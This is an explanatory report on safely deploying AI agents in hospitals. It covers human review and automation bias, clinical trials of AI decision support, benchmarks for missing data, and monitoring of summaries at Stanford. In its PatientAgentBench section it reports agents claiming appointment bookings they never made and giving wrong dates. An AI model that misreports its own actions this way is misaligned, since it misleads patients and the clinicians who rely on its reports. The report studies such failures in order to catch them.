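| FDA review test | Developers | Indirectly: the clinician needs the basis of the advice, but the developer need not publish the prompt | Yes, including missing inputs |
| HTI-1 disclosures | Suppliers of certified record systems | No specific item | Mainly the data used to train the model |
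| EU AI Act | Suppliers and hospitals | Indirectly, as part of the whole system | Yes, including data that the hospital controls |
| American Medical Association brief | Physicians, developers and healthcare organizations, without legal force | By implication, as part of development and deployment | By implication, for the same reason |

None of them clearly requires a hospital to show clinicians the prompt. But under the EU Act, a hospital that changes a system's purpose can take on the supplier's duties. Rewriting a note-taking assistant's prompt so that the assistant recommends treatments might count as such a change.

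Hospitals can fill this gap themselves by naming the person who approves the prompt, the person who chooses the data sources, the person who sets the permission level for each action, and the person who can switch the agent off at night. If the agent then renews lisinopril for a patient with a dangerously high potassium level, the hospital can ask the person who chose the data sources why the agent had no blood results, and the person who set the permission level why it could renew the drug without them.

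## Arranging human review that can catch errors

When an agent may only draft or propose, the patient's safety depends on the person who approves its work. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, reports that the documents agree most clearly that clinicians should check the drafts, although they define checking in different ways. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, for example, asks clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". A doctor who has only the record can confirm that a draft agrees with it, but not that the record is true.

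Human review is an effective check only if the reviewer has information that could expose the mistake, enough time to use it, and the authority to change what happens next.

### Reading the chart or seeing the patient

Suppose an agent prepares a summary before a man's visit to a heart clinic. It reports that his last potassium level was normal and that he takes metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. The record shows a high potassium result, so the first statement contradicts it. The medication list includes metoprolol, but he stopped taking it a month ago because it made him dizzy, and he has not told anyone. The metoprolol statement is a record error, meaning it matches the record but is wrong about the patient.

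A chart reviewer, who reads the same record as the agent, can catch the potassium mistake by opening the result. But this reviewer would approve the metoprolol statement because it matches the medication list. A bedside reviewer, who has seen the patient, can catch the metoprolol mistake by asking him which tablets he took that morning.

Suppose an agent makes ten serious errors, of which six contradict the record and four are record errors. A chart reviewer who catches 80% of the contradictions and none of the record errors finds 4.8 errors on average and misses 5.2. More time or training might raise the catch rate for contradictions to 95%, but the reviewer would still miss 4.3 errors on average.

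| Reviewer | Contradictions caught (of 6) | Record errors caught (of 4) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only, catches 80% of contradictions | 4.8 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Chart only, catches 95% | 5.7 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Chart only, perfect | 6 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Chart at 80%, and has seen the patient | 4.8 | 2 | 3.2 |

The reviewer in the last row misses half of the record errors, yet still lets fewer errors through than a perfect chart reviewer.

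These numbers are invented, and the true mix will vary by task. A chart reviewer may also suspect a record error, for instance because two notes disagree, but will usually have to ask someone to settle the question. Better models will increase the share of errors that come from the record, because they reduce contradictions without correcting the record. If a new model cut the contradictions from six to one, the 80% reviewer would catch only 16% of the remaining errors, compared with 48% before.

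Review has to draw on both the chart and the patient, though one person need not check both. Someone who has seen the patient can still miss things. The doctors who examined the feverish woman in the dark missed her infected leg, and a nurse who met a patient an hour ago has no way of knowing from that meeting that the summary omits a drug reaction from 2019. Software can do much of the comparison with the chart, which leaves staff more time to find out what the chart lacks.

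### How much reviewers miss on the page

A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic even for errors that are visible on the page. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

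Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed the error. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

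A doctor could have caught all of these errors using the patient's message and up-to-date medical knowledge, without visiting the patient. In the invented example, a chart reviewer who caught only a third of the contradictions would miss about eight of the ten errors.

The simulation shows that reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of their performance. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Nobody wrote replies without the drafts, so the simulation does not show that the drafts made care worse. A tired doctor writing from scratch might also have missed the clot.

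Hospitals often measure how much clinicians edit a draft, but this can be misleading. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. The patient's own clinicians had written one, and a tool in Epic that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the other. Ten resident doctors read each chart for 10 minutes and then had 3 minutes to improve each account, without being told which was which. On average they changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text.

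Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, again without knowing their origin. They rated the AI-based accounts as more complete, but found more false or invented statements in them. The clinicians' account had fewer such errors in 26% of 200 comparisons, and the AI-based account had fewer in 9.5%. The rest were ties, and most of the differences were slight.

Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were closer to the hospital's quality standard, but the residents may also have been less suspicious of polished text. The study's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions and the number of errors the residents removed is unknown. A hospital that tracked only the amount of editing would have recorded a success and missed the extra errors.

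Everyone who edited or rated the accounts was a chart reviewer. As in the San Francisco comparison, the raters could have mistaken true but unrecorded facts for inventions. This may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the clinicians, which makes their lower error rate more convincing. Many of the AI's errors were about the order of events. The tool had been working from summaries of summaries because the older models had short context windows. Newer models don't need this workaround.

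### When the machine is wrong

The residents may have been showing automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. Penda's green check mark could cause the second form when it appears over a faulty treatment plan.

Researchers were studying automation bias in medicine before language models became common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial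 protection.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

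Doctors given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the harm came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

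No group in that trial worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. Current models are wrong much less often on ordinary cases. That leaves fewer chances for harm, but each error may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved 200 good drafts has little reason to suspect the next one.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assists with specialist consultations. The researchers tested whether a computer could tell notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting PreA's assessments. The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing notes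 in bulk could easily miss one wrong statement that a doctor accepted. Similar notes could also mean that the doctors ignored PreA.

The size of the bias seems to depend on the setting. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. Hospitals can try to reduce this deference by making the output easier to verify.

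### When the machine is right

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. The best evidence comes from a trial of AI Consult, Penda's tool for checking clinicians' work. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

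The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

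The raw percentages and the adjusted ratio probably point in different directions because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to each group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
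|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients came from Clinic A. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for both clinic and clinician, so their odds ratio is a fairer comparison than the raw percentages. Their estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

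The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a modest improvement would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. Better decisions might therefore change few outcomes.

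A panel of six family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so most of these 716 unjustified responses were not outright rejections. Even if the panel judged every outright rejection and every case of full compliance unjustified, clinicians followed only part of the advice in at least 289 of the 716. For example, a clinician might order the recommended test but still prescribe the unnecessary antibiotic.

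The panel graded written notes, so its members were chart reviewers too. If a clinician skipped a recommended test because the patient could not afford it, but did not record that reason, the panel may have called a sensible decision unjustified. Undocumented reasons probably do not explain most of the 716, but they could explain a fair number.

The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians follow the alerts. In Penda's earlier study, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching and feedback, so ordinary feedback may help more than redesigning the alert. The feedback has to address both ignoring sound alerts and following bad ones, because clinicians who learn only to comply will also follow the 4% of alerts that are unsafe or inappropriate.

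### Links to sources and warning lights

The common remedies differ in which errors they can expose:

| Remedy | Contradictions of the record | Record errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link from each statement to its source | Yes, if the reader opens it | No | Seconds per statement |
| A required check with the patient | Occasionally | Yes, for the facts checked | Minutes per patient |
| A second chart reader | Yes | Rarely | Twice the reading time |
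| Close review of a sample | Yes, within the sample | Only if someone also sees those patients | Hours per month |
| Planted errors | Shows how many the reviewers catch | No | Preparation, and possibly staff goodwill |

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI-generated summary to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The links make checking much faster, and they should work well for a potassium result because the number either matches the note or doesn't.

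Links are riskier when they support advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

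When the system was wrong and the doctor had been right, the citations strongly affected whether the doctor kept the correct answer. Doctors kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the passages supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

These groups are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the passages supported the system's answer after they had seen it. Doctors already inclined to believe the answer may have judged the passages more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, a passage about the right disease can look like proof without settling the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

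Links to the record can't expose errors in it, and may make those errors more convincing. A doctor who doubted that the man in the heart clinic was taking metoprolol would click the link, find the drug on the medication list and stop doubting.

Another remedy is to direct the reviewer's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 72 doctors ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. They told half the doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and showed them a red, yellow or green light for each case, based on the average rating from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

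This is a useful gain from a simple change, though the trial can't show whether the light or the accuracy figure produced it. The light also depends on the data the models receive. Three models given a medication list that includes "metoprolol" would have no basis for rating the statement as doubtful.

### Sending someone to the patient

A four-month-old boy came to one of Penda's clinics with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. His heart rate was high, so AI Consult showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public that she would have missed it on any other day.

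Neither the model nor a second doctor reading the notes could have heard the murmur. The alert was valuable because it sent someone to examine the child. An agent can help catch record errors in the same way, by asking for one specific observation, such as "Ask which heart tablets he took this morning." The form should require the patient's answer or a measurement, because someone can tick a box marked "verified" without checking anything.

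In an emergency, the alert can go directly to people who will visit the bedside. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who attend hospital patients who suddenly get worse. Fewer inpatients died with the automatic calls, but the team went out more often, and each call takes it away from other work. The study found an association, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the lower mortality.

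Automatic instructions are most dangerous when staff have to act on them before assessing the patient. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that hospital systems sometimes direct nurses' care before the nurses have evaluated the patient. Suppose a sepsis alert calls for a large volume of fluid, and the nurse finds that the patient is on dialysis for kidney failure. She has caught a serious error, but this helps only if the rules allow her to hold the fluid while she calls a doctor. National Nurses United, a US union, wants protection for nurses who override AI recommendations, according to OR Manager (2025). Without that protection, hospitals make it risky for nurses to correct the errors they are expected to catch.

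### Second readers

A second chart reader can catch more contradictions but no record errors. If two readers each independently caught 80% of the contradictions, together they would catch 96%, but about 4.2 of the ten errors in the invented example would still get through. Replacing one reader with a nurse who asks the patient and finds half of the record errors would reduce that number to 3.2.

Real readers are not independent either, since a fluent sentence that misleads one doctor may well mislead another. They also disagree about what counts as a fault. When two senior doctors at NYU Langone compared the same pair of accounts, they gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating.

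The AI itself can be the second reader, commenting only after the doctor has reached a view. Having the doctor write down that view first may be worthwhile because it leaves a record of disagreement, but it does not prevent automation bias. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors committed to an answer before they saw the system's, and some still gave up correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that compared this order with the reverse. Doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources in both orders, but neither order clearly beat the AI working alone.

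The people who receive a summary are often better reviewers than another author would be, because they have to use it. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that nurses reviewed 117 summaries written after children's operations. They found that AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but questions remained about accuracy and timeliness. A nurse about to look after the child can also check the summary against the child's condition.

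Readers may also need help finding omissions. *CARE* (2026) describes software that compares a summary with its source and points out important facts that are missing. In a small test with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, the clinicians found more of the omissions when they had the software's help, but the gain of 9.9 percentage points was not statistically significant. They spent about eight seconds per sentence of the source text. At that speed, checking a summary against a 2,000-sentence chart would take nearly four and a half hours, so no hospital can expect a doctor to find every omission by rereading the chart.

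### Samples and planted errors

A hospital can't tell from approved drafts alone whether its reviewers are catching errors, because a reviewer who changes nothing may have received good drafts or may have stopped reading. The hospital can tell which by inserting known mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they catch 40 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%.

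The experiments by Biro, Dratsch and Qazi and their colleagues all used deliberately chosen errors, but there seems to be little or no published evidence from hospitals that plant errors in everyday work. The danger is that a planted error reaches a real patient. Using copies of old charts in a separate exercise is safer, but people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. The result would then be an upper limit on what they catch during a busy shift.

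Planted errors test how well people read the chart, but measuring record errors requires visiting patients. A hospital could choose 60 summaries at random and have a nurse or pharmacist check the main facts with each patient. If 5% of summaries contained a record error that this conversation would expose, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At ten minutes each, the visits would take ten hours. They protect only the sampled patients, but they show which facts are most often wrong, and the hospital can then require a check of those facts for everyone.

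### Fitting review into a shift

Human review can work well when the reviewer has something independent to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note remembers what it was supposed to say, an advantage that someone approving an agent's summary of a stranger doesn't have.

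In simulations, editing each AI-drafted note took an average of 4.5 minutes, according to the same review. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. This only sometimes replaces time the doctor would have spent writing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. If managers have already used the expected time savings to book more patients, doctors no longer have that time for checking drafts.

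Nurses do much of this checking too. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, open with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She uses at least eight kinds of AI and spends part of the night looking for errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders. When she goes to check on one patient, an alert from a remote nurse sends her to another who might fall. A composite story can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how a bedside check prompted by software can displace one that a nurse had decided to make.

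Measuring reviewers also has a drawback. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of nursing professionals reported that their employers' AI tracked their behavior. Nurses who expect a low catch rate to count against them have a reason to flag everything or to avoid the reviewing role. Reporting results for the whole team and cutting the number of drafts per person when the catch rate falls would give them less to fear.

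For a ward that discharges six patients a day, a workable arrangement might begin with software that compares each draft summary with the chart. A doctor then spends three minutes per summary checking the statements the software flags and a short fixed list of items, such as allergies, pending results and treatments that must continue. A nurse spends four minutes going through the drug list and follow-up plan with each patient. The two reviews take 42 minutes of staff time a day. Either the doctor or the nurse can hold the summary until someone resolves a disagreement. If the patient says he stopped metoprolol a month ago, the nurse should tell the doctor and correct the medication list as well as the summary, or the agent will repeat the error in its next draft.

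## Testing the agent and tracing errors in use

A nurse who learns that a patient stopped taking metoprolol a month ago has caught one error in the agent's summary. The hospital also needs to know how often the agent makes such errors and why, and it should find out as much as it can before using the agent on a ward.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets developers compare models under the same conditions. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, from which developers learn little about how an agent behaves in a conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon researchers, comes closer to real use by having a language model play a patient with an invented history and one of six personalities, such as anxious, terse or confused. The agent receives the patient's record and 15 tools for jobs like booking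 appointments and requesting refills, but not the patient's story, so it has to ask why the patient has come.

Ten models each held 1,200 of these conversations. Two of the ten, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They also received the log of tool use, so they could check whether an agent had booked an appointment or only claimed to. An average score of at least 3 counted as a pass.

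| Quality | Pass rate, weakest model | Pass rate, strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the patient's task | 93% | 100% |
| Clinical safety | 56% | 99% |
| Using the tools correctly | 58% | 98% |
| Judging how urgently the patient needs care | 32% | 88% |

Nearly every agent did what the patient asked, but many processed a refill or a change of pharmacy without asking about symptoms, even when the record showed a complicated illness. The weakest model often reported bookings it had never made. Some of the stronger agents told patients that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3.

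A routine conversation with little to test gets a safety score of 4 by default, so a 99% pass rate does not mean that the agent handled 99% of dangerous situations well. The two models used as judges also ranked first and second overall. They were not told which model they were scoring, and on the 75 conversations that eight clinicians also rated, the judges' safety scores were almost a full point lower than the clinicians'. The judges are therefore unlikely to have been lenient in general, but this comparison doesn't rule out that each gave higher scores to responses in its own style.

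The benchmark has a larger gap for an agent that works only from data. It will seldom include a patient whose story contradicts the record, such as a man who has quietly stopped taking the metoprolol his record lists, because one request to a language model produces both the record and the story. About 2% of the cases contain an implausible combination, such as a disease of old age in a child, and Vatanparvar and colleagues kept these to see whether agents would question the data. The weaker models tended to proceed as if the data were correct. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average safety score of 3.35 on ordinary cases and 2.67 on these.

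Newer models now outperform the ones in this test, and a hospital's own instructions would also change the results. When the researchers used the benchmark's findings to rewrite one model's instructions, its pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every quality. Part of that gain may come from tailoring the instructions to the scoring criteria, so a hospital should test its agent on cases that its prompt writers have not seen.

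### Taking one fact away

A team can test whether an agent notices missing information by taking a case in which one fact decides the right action and changing only that fact. Suppose the agent is asked to renew lisinopril for a patient whose potassium was dangerously high this morning.

| Version of the case | What the agent receives | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Potassium 6.1 this morning | Stops the renewal and alerts a clinician |
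| Removed | No potassium result | Writes that it found no result and asks for a test |
| Delayed | Only last year's result, 4.2 | Gives the date and does not treat the result as current |
| Falsified | 4.2 in the results, but 6.1 in this morning's note | Points out the conflict and asks someone to check |

An agent can detect a false value only if it conflicts with something else the agent can read. If the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples and every entry gives the result as 4.2, no agent could detect the mistake from the record.

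The complete version matters as much as the altered ones, because an agent that always asks for more information would pass the other three. For this reason, *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of questions about real, anonymized hospital records. The database contains an answer to one question in each pair but not to the other, which differs by a single condition. There are 5,486 pairs, with 1,008 set aside for testing. The researchers altered only the questions, so the test covers requests that the record cannot support but not cases where a result has been removed from the record.

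In one question, the agent must find the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium first rose above 6.0. The patient received 10 units of insulin at 9:00 and none after the high potassium result at 10:00. An agent that answers "10 units" has found a real dose but overlooked the order of events. To succeed, an agent must answer that there was no such dose and have run a search that shows this.

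Across seven large models, the average success rate was 62.2% on answerable questions and 37.9% on their unanswerable partners.

| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |

Newer models exist, and the second column is a little harsh because an agent also failed if it rightly declined to answer but had not searched for the evidence. Even so, a buyer who looked only at the first column would think Kimi K2.5 almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two columns together also give a range for how often each model got both halves of a pair right. For GPT-5.4, the range is 34.1% to 55.8% of pairs.

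Telling the models to check their evidence changed their success on unanswerable questions by only −0.5 to +6.1 percentage points. Training worked much better. It raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-14B, from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable questions and from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable ones. Training on similar questions inflated these scores, but the result suggests that developers can teach this skill.

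Other tests remove information from medical exam questions. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) deletes either the correct answer or the description of the patient, and adds an option such as "There is not enough information to answer this question." *When Confidence Fails* (2026) uses a similar option and also compares the confidence a model reports with the probability it gave to its chosen letter. Both tests list the honest answer as an option, which a patient's record never does, so the task is probably easier in these tests than on a ward.

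When the options are removed, someone has to judge whether a free-text reply makes clear that information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that how safe a model looked could depend on whether a person or another model from the same company judged it. A hospital should therefore have its own clinicians score at least a sample of replies.

An agent that detects missing information should also be able to identify what it needs. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests this by giving a model part of a case. The model may diagnose the patient, hand over to a clinician or request one hidden item, which it receives before making its final choice. This separates models that only decline from those that can name the useful test. How much the missing item contributes to the answer also matters. In Qiu and colleagues' liver cancer cases, the model was still right nearly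 four times in five without any scans, so a few correct answers are poor evidence that an agent can detect missing information.

### Checking summaries automatically

Tests before launch cover a limited number of cases, and nobody can reread every chart once an agent is in use. Stanford therefore has software check a sample of ChatEHR's summaries. For this, Stanford adapted a method called VeriFact, which works in four steps.

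In the first two steps, which make up the search by meaning described earlier, the software cuts the summary and the record into short passages, then matches each summary passage with up to 200 from the record. Neighboring passages share 50 characters, so a cut is less likely to separate a drug from its dose.

In the third step, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the summary passage with its matches and decides whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in the passage. A fact that follows only with outside medical knowledge counts as unsupported. The model answers true or false, with a short explanation. A second prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations, which appear nowhere in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. This prompt also rates the worst harm the summary could cause if nobody corrected it, on five levels from none to death.

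Suppose a summary reads "Potassium 3.5 on Monday; heart ultrasound normal." The record shows potassium of 5.1 on Monday and 3.5 on Tuesday, and the patient never had a heart ultrasound. The checker should report one inaccuracy and one hallucination. If the patient did have a normal ultrasound, but the report was not among the 200 matching passages, the checker would wrongly label the statement a hallucination. The checker could also accept a false statement, because an old passage can seem to support something that is no longer true.

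Shah and colleagues ran the checker twice:

| | July 2025 pilot | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The summaries varied widely around these averages. In the later sample, those with more than one unsupported claim must have averaged roughly four each. A doctor who has read several summaries with no unsupported claims could easily get a bad one next.

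Inaccuracies were about twice as common as hallucinations. The typical mistakes in the pilot, such as a wrong order of events or a mixed-up number, are hard to spot because each contains some real information. For example, a summary might describe tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. The figures also depend on the checker's accuracy, and Shah and colleagues don't report how often their adapted version of it agreed with clinicians.

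### What the checker cannot find

Like the detector for Epic's IP Insights, VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, so it cannot find omissions. Asking a second model whether anything is missing may not help much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on notes that AI scribes draft from recorded visits, and found that the judging models did little better than chance at detecting omissions. This is probably because an omission leaves no text to examine.

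The judge works better when software first lists the facts in the transcript and then prompts it with a question about each one, such as whether the note mentions the reaction to penicillin. This method also identifies the missing fact, but it costs about ten times as much per note as a single, carefully optimized request. It would cost far more for a summary of a whole record, which may contain thousands of facts. For those summaries, a hospital could limit the questions to the short fixed list that its doctors already check by hand.

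Other software looks for mistakes in the record by comparing one part with another. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes a system that compares doctors' notes with the tables of measurements and drugs. It scored 74 out of 100 on a scale that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, and 70 when the researchers renamed the tables and columns. Results will therefore probably be somewhat worse at a hospital whose database uses unfamiliar names. In one set of tasks from *HealthAgentBench* (2026), agents have up to an hour to find errors that researchers planted in hospital data, such as details that contradict a patient's recorded age or sex.

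Such tools can show that two entries in a record disagree, but someone usually has to find out which is right. VeriFact compares the output with the record, and these tools compare the record with itself. Neither compares the record with the patient, so hospital staff still need to visit a sample of patients, as described earlier.

### Monitoring at Stanford

Stanford's team keeps a test set of patient data, the prompt and the answers clinicians agreed on for each ChatEHR automation. Engineers rerun this set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model.

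They also extract the data again for some of the same patients and compare it with the saved copy, which catches faults that rerunning the saved cases would miss. For example, if the laboratory renamed its potassium test and ChatEHR's software no longer recognized it, the model would still pass its test on the saved cases, but the live system would receive no potassium results.

The software logs how long each request takes, how many tokens it uses and any error codes. Clinicians can also mark whether they agree with an automation's suggestion, and the team adds their answers to the test set. They agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions and 77.9% of the suggestions about which surgical patients might also need a medical team.

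These percentages show how many of the software's suggestions were good, but not how many patients it missed. If the hospice tool read 600 charts, flagged 20 and missed 5 other eligible patients, a clinician who read 60 of the 580 unflagged charts, chosen at random, would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the same pattern repeated every day, the chance of finding at least one missed patient within a week would be 98%. Reading 60 charts a day is a lot of work, but the team could do it for one week after each major change.

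The chat window is harder to monitor because nobody knows in advance what doctors will ask. Stanford logs each question and answer with the data sources and time range, groups the questions by task, and runs the fact-checker on a sample of summaries. Only about 5% of users click thumbs up or down, and two-thirds of that feedback is positive. The positive share was 95.6% for finding obstacles to a patient's discharge but 72.6% for summarizing a patient's history, so the team has reason to check history summaries more closely.

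Users can report only the errors they notice, and the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages in the earlier simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore help a hospital choose what to investigate, but they can't measure how often the agent makes errors. Shah and colleagues also warn that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and suggest tracking how often they open the source documents. A hospital could then notice a decline in checking before any patient is harmed.

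### Tracing an error to its source

When someone reports a bad summary, the investigators should first write down the single fact that was missing or wrong. They then follow that fact from the patient to the reader and note every point where it was lost or changed.

| Source of the error | How to recognize it | What the hospital must have logged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody observed the patient | Staff and patient agree that no one looked, asked or measured | Who examined what and when, with "not examined" separate from "normal" |
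| The record was wrong or late | Someone knew the fact, but the record lacked or contradicted it when the agent ran | Times of measurement and entry, and every later correction |
| Retrieval missed it | The fact was in the record but not in the model's input | The exact input, the data types, the time range and any failed searches |
| An instruction excluded it | The fact was in the input, and reappears when the team changes the instruction | The version of the prompt, with its examples and thresholds |
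| The model misread or dropped it | The fact was in the input, and no instruction explains the error | The model version, the full output, and each tool request with its result |
| The reviewer passed it | The error was in the text that a person approved | The draft and final texts, the time spent, and which sources the reviewer opened |

Investigators tracing an error need the record as it stood when the agent ran. The current chart may include a result that arrived an hour after the agent wrote its summary, and they could wrongly conclude that the agent missed it.

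A bad instruction and a misreading can both produce the wrong output from the right input, so the team needs an experiment to tell them apart. It can run the saved input ten times with the original prompt and ten times with one line changed. If a needed fact is missing from nine of the first ten summaries but only one of the second ten, the original line probably caused the omission. One run of each would be weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

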